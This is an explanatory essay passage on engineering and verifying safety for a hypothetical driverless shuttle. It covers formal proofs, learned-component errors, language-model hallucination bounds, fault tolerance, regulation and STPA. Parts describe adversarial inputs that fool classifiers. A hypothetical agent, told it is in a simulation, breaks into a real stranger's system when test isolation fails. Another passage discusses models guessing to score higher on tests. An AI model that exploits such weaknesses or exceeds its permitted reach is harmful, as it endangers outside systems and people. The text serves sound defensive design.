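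Regulators deal with the shortage of evidence differently. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities do not ask for statistics on design faults and instead check that the developers followed good practices. The British authority that certified the Airbus A320 admitted that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software, as *Design for Validation* recounts. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and for independent checks that include statistical testing. This is feasible partly because each system is only one of several layers of protection and so has a less extreme reliability target.

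Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful about measurement. He shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He is concerned with the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows an operator to stop reducing a risk when the cost of a further step would far exceed its benefit. An engineer who follows a standard but doesn't measure reliability where possible may miss a worthwhile step.

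### What a proof can remove

Unlike a test, a proof can cover all of a program's inputs. A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a small piece of software called a proof checker verifies each step. If the checker accepts the proof, the program matches its specification for every input the proof covers, however rare.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which parts of memory each program can use. In 2009 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified. Under the proof's assumptions, whole classes of fault are absent, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later work extended the result to the machine code that the processor runs, so it no longer depends on the compiler translating the C code correctly.

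CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had found more than 325 bugs in C compilers over several years of testing with randomly generated programs, with some in every compiler they tried. CompCert's bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover. About six processor-years of testing found no wrong translations in the verified part.

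In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problem existed yet. The microkernel and the compiler are strong candidates. It is too pessimistic to claim that conventional software of this size will always contain some design faults.

Engineers have not done this more often mainly because it takes so much work. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, for a program much smaller than a driving system. AI models can now write much of such a proof, which reduces the largest part of that work. Engineers do not have to trust the model, because the checker verifies every step. They do have to read the statement that the model proved, since a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. The shuttle team may now be able to prove that the planner's search routine never discards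 a plan that meets the written definition of "safe", instead of only removing the bugs it happens to find in the routine.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) has the same aim for AI systems that act in the world. Its approach combines a *world model*, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, so certainty is not required. The world model can be incomplete, but it must cover the effects that matter for safety and, where feasible, should include too many dangers rather than too few.

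Developers could use this approach to check the shuttle's speed past parked vehicles. The world model would include how hard the shuttle brakes and where a child might appear, and the specification would require that the shuttle not hit the child. Ignoring any delay before braking, the verifier could approve speeds up to 8 m/s if the model allows a child to appear as little as 8 m ahead, but only up to 4 m/s if that distance is 2 m. The developers would have to write down the distance they assumed, which might otherwise remain hidden in the code, and anyone could then dispute it.

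### What a proof depends on

A proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings. The seL4 proof, for example, assumes that the processor and memory work correctly. If a particle flips a bit, the theorem remains true but the program may do the wrong thing. In late 2025, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data on A320-family aircraft. Error-correcting memory, which is a form of fault tolerance, can make the assumption hold more often.

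The world model can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the team proves that the shuttle always starts to brake in time for a stop line, assuming a braking rate of 4 m/s². On wet leaves the brakes might manage only 2.5 m/s². The shuttle then needs 20 m to stop instead of 12.5 m and ends up 7.5 m past the line, without contradicting the proof. The team can allow for this by assuming weaker brakes, though this makes the service slower. Mechanical engineers routinely add such margins, but Littlewood and Strigini note that software has no general equivalent because it lacks a clear measure of stress.

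A margin would not help with a missing requirement either, such as the one that led to the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. A proof that the lander's code met its written requirements would have succeeded. The problem is worse for learned components, because nobody has a complete specification for them. A sorted list can be defined in a few lines, but teams train networks to detect pedestrians because they cannot define which of the 2^(24 million) possible camera images show one.

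For these reasons, the remaining obstacle to proof is usually a lack of evidence. A mathematician can determine whether the code satisfies the specification, but only observation can show whether the developers' model matches real streets. If the developers claim that the real world departs from their model less than once in a billion hours, the 3/p rule applies to that claim too. Proof still helps because it narrows the doubt to a list of assumptions, some of which are easy to check. Braking rates, for example, are much easier to measure than the reliability of a whole driving system.

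People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, as a reason why proof must fail. According to the theorem, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, given any program A, an engineer can build a program B that runs A and then releases the shuttle's brakes. B is dangerous only if A eventually finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether B is dangerous could therefore always determine whether A finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

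The theorem shows that no checker can, even in principle, give the right answer for every program. Developers can still prove that some programs are safe, as the seL4 team did for its microkernel. They can also build a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" but never wrongly approves a program. The shuttle's developers can write the planner in a style that such a checker can handle and rewrite any part that it cannot approve.

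### Mistakes that training does not remove

Learned components would make some mistakes even with unlimited training data. Suppose that at dusk the shuttle's camera sometimes records the same dark blur, and that the blur is a person in 30% of cases and a litter bin in the other 70%. A network that has to choose one answer for this blur will be wrong at least 30% of the time. More pictures would only make its estimate of these percentages more precise.

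In general, if η(x) is the probability that image x shows a person, the best possible classifier errs on it with probability η(x) or 1 − η(x), whichever is smaller. The average over all images is the *Bayes error*, or irreducible error. If one image in 10,000 contains the ambiguous blur, those images alone add 3 errors per 100,000 images.

This is impossible in principle, but only when the input is fixed and the system must choose between two answers. A laser scanner might distinguish the person from the bin by shape. Half a second later, the shuttle is 5 m closer and the camera may have a clearer view. The shuttle can also slow down for every such blur, which avoids missing a person, but 70% of the time it would be slowing for a litter bin.

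Another source of mistakes is *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. Even a change in how often familiar conditions occur can raise the error rate. Suppose the network makes a mistake in one of 1,000 images in clear weather and in one of 50 in fog. If fog accounts for 1% of the test images, the overall error rate is about 0.12%. In a November when fog accounts for 20% of the images, the rate rises to 0.48%, about four times as high, although the network has not changed.

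Developers can correct for fog if they know how common it will be. They have no such figure for a vehicle that comes onto the market next year or a costume that appears only at a local festival. They can retrain the network for each new case they discover, but they cannot show that they have discovered them all, and they face the same problem whenever the street changes. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers shortcomings of this kind, and some systems are designed to detect unfamiliar inputs while running.

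*Adversarial inputs* are harder still, because somebody chooses them to cause a mistake. In 2013 researchers found that changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier give a wrong answer. To see why, suppose a simplified network's score for "person" is a weighted sum of 3 million numbers, one for each colour of each pixel in a 1,000 by 1,000 image, with weights of similar size. An attacker shifts every number slightly in whichever direction lowers the score, so 3 million tiny effects add up. With random noise of the same size, most of the effects cancel out, and the total grows only with the square root of 3 million, so the deliberate change is about 1,700 times more effective.

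Engineers learn little about such attacks from tests with ordinary or noisy images. The 3/p rule does not apply, because it assumes that failures occur by chance, and an attacker can search for an input that normal driving would not produce in a billion hours. Training on altered images makes attacks harder, and for some networks engineers can prove that no change below a certain size alters the answer. That proof does not cover a sticker on a stop sign, which changes a few pixels greatly. Nobody knows how to show that a large network is free of such weaknesses, although no one has proved that such a network is impossible.

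### Planners that run out of time

A planner that gives up completeness for speed can miss a safe plan. If the shuttle can choose among five manoeuvres every half second and plans ten seconds ahead, it has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would need three years to try them all. In a tenth of a second, it can check about one in a billion of them.

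Good algorithms can skip most of these sequences, but many planning problems have no known method that is fast in every case and never misses a solution. A computer five times as fast can look only half a second further ahead in the same time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even an AI with superhuman abilities cannot violate the laws of computational complexity.

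For the hardest problems, it may therefore be impossible in principle to guarantee finding the best plan before the deadline. But the shuttle does not always need the best plan. If it keeps a checked plan for stopping and uses that plan whenever the search runs out of time, an incomplete search may delay the passengers by a few minutes instead of causing a collision.

### The lower bound on language-model errors

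Kalai and colleagues mainly study *hallucinations*, plausible but false statements by language models. They prove that a *base model* must produce them, even if its training text contains no mistakes. A base model has learned to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant.

They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to statements in E. They then compare writing statements with the apparently easier task of judging them. In the judging task, half the statements come from the training distribution and are valid, while the other half are errors picked at random from E. The model can act as the judge if one counts a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the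 number of possible errors. If the judge is wrong at a rate of err_iiv, then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures *calibration*. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof covers the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error has a probability of only 1/(2|E|) in the judging task, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability. But a model with a small δ gives about the right total probability to all the statements the judge rejects. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest must belong to errors.

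Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small in a base model. If it were large, the model could fit its training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training would already have made that adjustment.

The bound is most useful for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small, and nothing in the other data helps the judge with a person the training text never mentions. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the number of such people from the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, roughly 20% of future questions will be about people whose birthdays it does not contain, so a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the correction terms in the full theorem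 lower this bound to about 18%, minus δ.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework from which this work grew defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version allows any division of statements into valid ones and errors, so it can classify statements by whether they are actually true.

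Kalai and colleagues argue that the bound does not make hallucinations inevitable for language models in general. They describe a simple system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, and it is consistent with the theorem because it is badly calibrated, with a large δ. Further training can also move a model away from calibration, so hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

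In practice, the further training has often encouraged guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence level t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

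Language models can make far fewer mistakes by declining to answer some questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. It made about a third as many mistakes with almost as many correct answers, but more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

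*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, tests a simple way to make models abstain more. The model answers each of 4,326 questions twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, while correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. The three other models tested showed the same pattern. Without this check, when the models were told they would lose three or nine points for a mistake, all four did worse than if they had declined every question, because they were too confident to abstain often enough.

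Abstaining is also easier for a chatbot than for a vehicle. A user who reads "I don't know" loses only a few seconds and can look up the answer elsewhere. If the shuttle's planner produces no output at 10 m/s, the shuttle keeps moving, so the planner's equivalent of "I don't know" has to be an instruction to brake. Even then, the shuttle needs 12.5 m of clear road to stop.

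## Writing safety requirements for faults that will occur

A team that relies on fault avoidance can write a short requirement, such as "the planner shall never use a wrong speed". No team can guarantee this for a shuttle, because particles flip bits, and no practical test could show that a shuttle met the requirement. Once the team accepts that some faults will occur, it needs a longer requirement. According to the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, a dependability specification must give the acceptable frequency and severity of failures, for specified classes of faults and a given environment. A shuttle can then have faults, and occasionally fail, without violating its specification.

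For the shuttle, the longer version might read: "If any one sensor, memory cell or computer gives a wrong value or no value, the shuttle shall switch to a healthy source or begin to brake within 0.5 s, and shall be stopped at the roadside within 60 s, in at least 99.9% of cases."

Each part of the requirement is necessary. Without the time limit, a shuttle that detected its wrong speed only after crossing the stop line would comply. Without the final state, it could comply by switching to a spare computer and driving all day without another spare. Without the percentage, one missed fault anywhere in the fleet would put the company in breach.

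### The fault hypothesis

The words "any one sensor, memory cell or computer" are the shuttle's *fault hypothesis*, the stated list of the kinds and numbers of faults the system must tolerate. Engineers design and test against this list. If two computers fail together, any behavior by the shuttle meets the requirement.

The number of spare computers a system needs depends partly on the kind of fault it must tolerate. One spare can replace a computer that stops. But if a computer keeps producing plausible wrong numbers, comparing it with a single spare can show that the two disagree but not which one is wrong.

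The number of faults means little without a period of time. Suppose faults occur at 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the shuttle has no redundancy left after the first one. If it still finishes an eight-hour shift, the chance of a second fault is 8 × 10⁻⁴, so double faults occur at 10⁻⁴ × 8 × 10⁻⁴ = 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the target for dangerous failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour, double faults account for 80% of it. If the shuttle instead parks within 60 seconds, they occur at less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and the team can reasonably leave them out of the hypothesis. This calculation assumes that the first fault does not make the second more likely.

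Aerospace engineers often state how many faults a system must tolerate, and how it must respond to each, in a phrase such as "fail-operational, then fail-safe". This means the system must continue its task after the first fault and reach a safe state after the second. NASA originally planned for the Space Shuttle's computers to keep operating after two faults and reach a safe state after a third, but reduced this to one fault and a second to save money.

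Automatic landing systems show how the choice depends on whether a human can take over. A *fail-passive* system disconnects after a fault and leaves the aircraft stable enough for the pilot to land it or climb away. In the thickest fog, a pilot may see the runway too late to do either safely, so airlines use fail-operational systems, which can complete the landing after a fault.

The driverless shuttle isn't in a safe state when it's moving at 10 m/s. It needs working brakes for at least 2.5 seconds to stop in its lane, and working steering as well to reach the roadside. Even a fail-safe shuttle therefore has to be fail-operational for up to a minute. ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, calls this period *emergency operation*.

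A fault hypothesis can also be wrong. In 1992 David Powell, a researcher at LAAS, defined *assumption coverage* as the probability that a system's assumptions about how its parts fail hold when a part fails. If one fault in 500 is of a kind the shuttle team never listed, and the shuttle handles none of those, the share of all faults it handles cannot reach 99.9%, however well it deals with the rest.

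### How often the handling may fail

If faults occur at a rate λ and the system handles a proportion c of them (the coverage), unhandled faults occur at a rate λ(1 − c). With λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour and a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, 1 − c can be at most 0.001, so the coverage must be at least 99.9%. This calculation treats every unhandled fault as dangerous. Some would do no harm, but the team needs evidence before it relies on this.

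To handle a fault, the shuttle must both detect the error and recover from it. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the shuttle handles 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8% of its faults. The remaining 0.2% gives 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, twice the target. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles running day and night would have about 880 faults a year and would mishandle nearly two of them, while the target allows about one. To meet the target, each step has to succeed about 99.95% of the time, or one has to succeed more often to make up for the other.

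An average coverage figure can also obscure poor coverage of one kind of fault. Suppose 90% of the shuttle's faults are lost signals and 10% are plausible wrong values. If the shuttle handles 99.99% of the lost signals and 99% of the wrong values, it misses 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.109% of all faults, just over the limit. Wrong values account for more than nine-tenths of those misses, so further work on lost signals would hardly help. The team would do better to state a separate coverage figure for each kind of fault.

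Backups can fail unnoticed. If the spare computer breaks down at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and a mechanic tests it once a year, it will be broken about 4.4% of the time on average, which limits coverage to less than 96%. Weekly tests reduce this to 0.084%, which is still most of the 0.1% allowed by the 99.9% coverage requirement. Daily tests reduce it to 0.012%. The coverage requirement therefore leads to a requirement for how often the shuttle tests its spare computer.

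ISO 26262 sets comparable targets for hardware. At its most demanding level, dangerous random hardware failures should occur less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour, and at least 99% of the fault rate in safety-related hardware should come from faults that either cannot cause a dangerous failure on their own or are caught by a safety mechanism. For software faults, the standard prescribes development practices instead of such rates. The shuttle team can still set a coverage target for software errors and estimate coverage by injecting faults, but it will have much less confidence in λ.

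### How long the handling may take

If the stored speed becomes wrong when an obstacle is 30 m ahead, the shuttle has 1.75 s before it must brake, as with the stop line. Detection and switch-over must both fit within this time. If a check runs every 0.2 s and reacts only after three disagreements in a row, detection can take 0.6 s, leaving 1.15 s for the switch-over.

ISO 26262 defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the shortest time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system must detect the fault and react to it within this interval. For the shuttle, the useful event to choose is the moment when it gets too close to the obstacle to stop, which gives an interval of 1.75 s. If the team chose the collision instead, which would come after 3 s, it might allow 2.9 s for detection and switch-over. The shuttle would then have only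 1 m left in which to brake and would hit the obstacle at 9.6 m/s.

The definition refers to the shortest time, so 30 m may be too generous. The table shows what happens if detection and switch-over take 0.5 s.

| Distance to obstacle when the fault occurs | Time before braking must begin | Result with a delay of 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1.75 s | Stops 12.5 m short |
| 17.5 m | 0.5 s | Stops just in time |
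| 15 m | 0.25 s | Hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s |
| 12.5 m | None | Hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s |

No detector is fast enough to prevent the collision in the last row, but the team can still avoid it by changing how the shuttle drives in normal operation. If the shuttle normally starts to brake 17.5 m before a stop, at a gentler 2.9 m/s², it has half a second to spare if a fault occurs. The brakes must also hold their last setting if the planner stops sending commands.

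The margin's value depends on how often a fault occurs just before braking. A shuttle that brakes 60 times an hour spends 60 × 0.5 = 30 s of each hour in the half-seconds before braking. About one fault in 120 will fall in those periods, causing late braking at a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, eight times the target if every case were dangerous. The margin is therefore clearly necessary for routine stops. Braking for a child who runs out from behind a van is much rarer. If it happens once in 1,000 hours, random faults in the half-second beforehand add only about 10⁻¹¹ per hour, which the team can ignore.

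This reasoning works for flipped bits because a particle strike is no more likely when a child is in the road. Design faults are different because a difficult scene can activate them. A network trained without examples of children in carnival costumes is most likely to fail when such a child is in the road, so the team cannot multiply the two probabilities as if they were independent.

### When nobody can list the correct outputs

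An engineer can specify the correct output of a speed sensor as the actual speed, but can't list the correct outputs of a planner or a pedestrian detector in the same way. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) links the new risks of AI to how developers build it, since an AI application essentially learns its behaviour from data instead of following fixed rules. A requirement for a planner or detector has to describe which outputs are unacceptable and allow any of the others.

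Carmakers use three ISO documents for different parts of this problem. ISO 26262 covers *functional safety*, which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 covers harm from systems that do not malfunction in that sense. Systems that sense their surroundings can behave hazardously even when they have none of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses (ISO, 2022, introduction). A typical case is a camera blinded by low sun. Under the broader 2004 definitions, some of these shortcomings would count as design faults.

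ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safer and to discover the unknown ones. For example, they might require the shuttle to detect an adult at 30 m with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, and limit how often it may fail.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI components. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which it can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it use the vehicle's safety requirements to derive requirements for the AI component, and then use those to derive requirements for the data. If the shuttle must detect children at dusk, the training and test sets need enough pictures of children at dusk, at distances that leave the shuttle time to brake. Requirements like this make gaps in the data easier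 to find, but only for conditions that somebody has thought to specify.

Limits on behaviour avoid part of this problem. The team could require that the shuttle never drive faster than it can stop within the distance it has confirmed to be clear. If that distance is d metres, the shuttle's speed may not exceed √(8d) m/s, so it may drive at up to 8 m/s when 8 m of road is clear. The planner may choose any route or manoeuvre within this limit, and a simple program can check the limit without any information about the reasons for that choice. The limit still depends on a reliable measurement of d.

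The operating domain is another kind of limit, and the shuttle must be able to detect its boundaries, so "no heavy rain" has to become a figure such as "no more than 8 mm of rain per hour". The requirements must also state what the shuttle does when it leaves the domain, because heavy rain can start mid-trip. The shuttle might then continue at 5 m/s to the next stop and let its passengers out.

Faults can also shrink the domain. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, proposed a "Minimum Equipment List" for automated vehicles, which names the subsystems that must be free of faults in each mode. Airlines use lists with the same name to decide whether an aircraft may take off with something broken. The shuttle might run day and night at 10 m/s with both cameras and the laser scanner working, but be restricted to daylight and 5 m/s if the scanner fails. Each combination of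 equipment, domain and permitted manoeuvres needs its own tests, so the team will probably want only a few combinations.

For a software agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on computers, the limits that correspond to stopping distance are on what it has permission to do and which of its actions someone can undo. Suppose the shuttle company uses an agent to maintain its maps and schedules. The company might let the agent read every map and propose changes, but install them on only five parked shuttles at a time. The old maps would be kept for 30 days. An employee would have to approve any deletion of trip records, because nobody can undo it.

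If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it makes ten mistakes a day. If 1% of those are irreversible, the company has one irreversible mistake every ten days. An employee who catches 90% of these reduces the rate to one every 100 days. Making half of the irreversible actions reversible, for instance by moving deleted records to an archive, would halve the rate to one every 200 days and leave the employee fewer requests to read. Permissions should also limit the size of each action, because a single command can delete one record or all of them.

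### The UN rules on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, governments at the UN's vehicle forum adopted worldwide requirements of this kind for driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The requirements are set out in two texts with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it takes effect only when a country incorporates it into national law. The law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not do so (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

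Regulation No. 185 is not in force yet and cannot apply before the end of January 2027. The formal notification by the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules should take effect sooner, in about a month.

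The rules treat driving in normal, critical and failure situations separately. The fault hypothesis for failure situations is very broad. One provision refers to "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". According to a proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, these words have no distinct meanings and together cover any failure in the system's ability to drive within its operating domain. This includes faults that other vehicle systems warn about, such as low tyre pressure; faults that produce no warning but that a driver would notice, such as a strange vibration; and faults in the automated driving system itself. Faults without a warning are demanding because a shuttle without a driver needs some other means of noticing a vibration.

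Manufacturers have to explain how the vehicle responds to faults. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment to the global regulation, tabled two weeks before the vote, that lists fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems and the removal of driving functions as possible responses. The vehicle falls back to what the rules call a *mitigated risk condition*, which corresponds to the safe state. An older UN regulation for automated lane keeping, reproduced by MarkLines, already required the system to manage all situations "including failures", but that system could first ask the driver to take over.

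Under the rules, the manufacturer sets most of the numbers. Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the January draft. The manufacturer must instead present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. A shuttle company would choose figures such as 0.5 s and 99.9% itself, and the authority would judge whether they were good enough. The same rules can therefore apply to a slow shuttle and a motorway lorry, but two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same evidence.

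Carmakers objected to the draft as too absolute and too vague. The draft required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US industry's trade group, called this unachievable because sensors get blocked, other people behave unpredictably and vehicles need distance to stop. It preferred a standard of no unreasonable risk. The group also objected that the draft's minimum standard, the performance of "a competent and careful human driver", cannot yet be measured.

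The second complaint is stronger. The word "cause" already excludes some unavoidable collisions. If a child runs out 8 m ahead of the shuttle, an investigator can ask whether 10 m/s was too fast beside a parked van. If it was not, the shuttle's driving did not cause the collision. The comparison with a human driver gives little guidance on flipped bits or failed processors, because people do not have those faults. It gives some guidance on how to respond to a fault, since a careful driver whose brakes felt weak would slow down and pull over.

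The definition of the safe state is also not fully settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that SAE International, an engineering society, pointed out in April that manufacturers must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place. The regulation does not define an unsafe place. On that reading, this category of reports would not have to include a shuttle that stopped on a level crossing. In September, three months after the vote, the British government still listed open questions about how to define the condition and what a vehicle must do after reaching it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Britain also suggested possible new requirements for vehicles whose expected remote support does not arrive.

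China's mandatory standard is more specific. China published it on July 30, 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a driverless vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The shuttle team could rank its responses the same way. If one camera failed, the shuttle could drive to the next stop, but if it lost all steering, it would have to stop in its lane.

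### Accidents without a broken part

All these requirements depend on somebody having thought of the right dangers. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, argues that many modern accidents happen even though every component does what its requirements specify, because the requirements are wrong or the components interact in a way nobody foresaw. More reliable components do not prevent such accidents. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's software would have shut the engines down just as early on two perfect computers as on one.

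Her method, STPA, starts from losses instead of parts. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to a pedestrian, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the *control structure*, which shows which people and components give commands, which receive them, and what feedback comes back. For the shuttle, this includes the remote operators and the managers who set the timetable, as well as the planner and the brakes. Next they examine each command for four ways it can be unsafe.

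| How a command can be unsafe | The shuttle's command to brake |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No braking with a person 12.5 m ahead |
| Given when it creates a hazard | Hard braking for a cloud of steam with a lorry close behind |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking begins 11.5 m before a person instead of 12.5 m |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The shuttle moves off while a passenger is still crossing in front of it |

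Finally, the analysts look for possible causes of each of these, including broken parts, missing feedback and a controller's incorrect model of the situation. The Waymo cars that stopped for school buses and then set off while the bus lights were still flashing fit the last row. An analyst could have found that case by asking what happens if the car stops braking too soon, without knowing which line of code would cause it.

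Fault-tolerance engineers can reply that a wrong requirement is a fault by the 2004 definitions, and that a system can sometimes tolerate it. Suppose the shuttle's requirements permit 10 m/s on every street and nobody thought of parked vans. The planner follows the requirements and drives past a van too fast. A separate limit that ties speed to the distance confirmed as clear would still slow the shuttle, because the limit is derived from the hazard rather than from the planner's requirements.

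The reply works only if somebody has written that limit correctly. If the same team forgets in both places that vans can hide children, the scanner may count the road beside the van as clear, and the limit won't help. So Leveson's objection is strongest against teams that build their fault hypothesis from a list of parts and ask only how each one might break. Those teams can use STPA to find the limits they need. STPA does not calculate how quickly or how reliably a system must enforce those limits, so they still need the time budget and the coverage arithmetic.

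A requirement can also rest on a false assumption. Suppose an AI company tests how well a software agent can break into computers, using test machines that are supposed to be isolated. The company tells the agent that everything it can reach is a simulation. If a network misconfiguration lets the machines reach the internet, the agent may break into a stranger's real system while following its instructions.

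Isolation makes other limits seem unnecessary, since an agent that can reach nothing outside can do no harm there. Once the isolation fails, the agent's own caution is the main safeguard left, and the false instruction may weaken that too. In STPA's terms, the controller's model of what it controls is wrong. A requirement that assumes this fault will occur would name it, for example: "If a test machine can reach any outside address, the run shall stop before the agent's next action." A small program could try to open such a connection before each run and at intervals during it. It would detect the misconfiguration whatever its cause, as long as the agent could not alter the program.

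## Detecting errors while the system runs

The shuttle's requirement allows half a second to respond to a fault, including the time needed to detect it. Engineers have good ways to detect a dead computer or a corrupted number. It is harder to detect that a camera network has missed a pedestrian, because nothing on board has the correct answer to check its output against.

Lussier and colleagues distinguish checks that run during service from checks that run while the system is out of service, such as the daily test of the shuttle's spare computer. A check in the depot can take minutes and test for dormant faults, but only a check that runs while the shuttle is driving can detect an error in time to brake.

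### Watchdogs, codes, comparisons and models

A *watchdog timer* is a countdown that raises an alarm unless a component restarts it regularly. If the shuttle's planner normally restarts a 0.2 s timer every 0.1 s, the shuttle travels at most 2 m between a planner crash and the alarm. Watchdogs catch crashes, endless loops and missed deadlines, but not wrong numbers sent on time. They can also miss a crash if a separate routine keeps restarting the timer after the planner has stopped.

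*HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes watchdogs on a driverless race car that can reach 175 mph. The car's software sends a regular "heartbeat" signal to the hardware that works the pedals and steering, and that hardware shuts off the engine if the heartbeat stops. The team's base station sends another heartbeat by radio, and the car stops if it loses that signal for some time.

*Error-detecting codes* add redundant bits to data. The simplest is a parity bit, which makes the total number of ones even. The shuttle's speed of 1010 has two ones, so its parity bit is 0. When a particle changes the number to 1000, the total becomes odd, which reveals the error. A second flip in the same number would make the total even again and hide the error. Longer codes catch more errors, and a 32-bit checksum misses only about one random corruption in 4 billion. But a code can only show that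 data has not changed since the system computed the code. If the processor miscalculates the speed before storing it, the code will match the wrong number.

*Comparison of duplicates* means running two units that do the same job and checking whether their outputs match. It catches almost any fault that affects only one unit. It misses faults that both units share, so if two planners both wrongly assume a braking rate of 6 m/s², their outputs will still match. Readings from real sensors never match exactly, so the comparison needs a tolerance. If the shuttle accepts differences of up to 0.5 m/s between its speed sensors, a reading of 9.5 m/s instead of 10 can go undetected, and the shuttle will stop 1.2 m beyond the line.

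*Plausibility checks* test whether a value is possible. If an error changes the stored speed from 10 m/s to 8 m/s within a tenth of a second, a range check misses it because the shuttle often drives at 8 m/s. A rate-of-change check catches it because the drop is five times the 0.4 m/s that the brakes can achieve in that time. A sensor that drifts by 0.01 m/s every second passes both checks, but its reading is wrong by 2 m/s after 200 seconds. The race car's software applies similar limits to its own commands. It never commands acceleration and braking at once, and it reduces the maximum steering angle from 24 degrees below 35 mph to 10 degrees above 100 mph.

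*Model-based diagnosis* compares what the system does with what a model predicts. Half a second of braking at 4 m/s² should slow the shuttle by 2 m/s. If it slows by only 1.25 m/s, it is braking at only 2.5 m/s², even though each speed reading is plausible on its own. The pattern of discrepancies can help locate the fault. If a single wheel slows too little, its brake is probably weak, and if the wheels lock while the shuttle keeps moving, the road is slippery. The method needs an accurate model. A model that ignores slopes would raise a brake alarm on every steep descent.

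### False alarms for each real error

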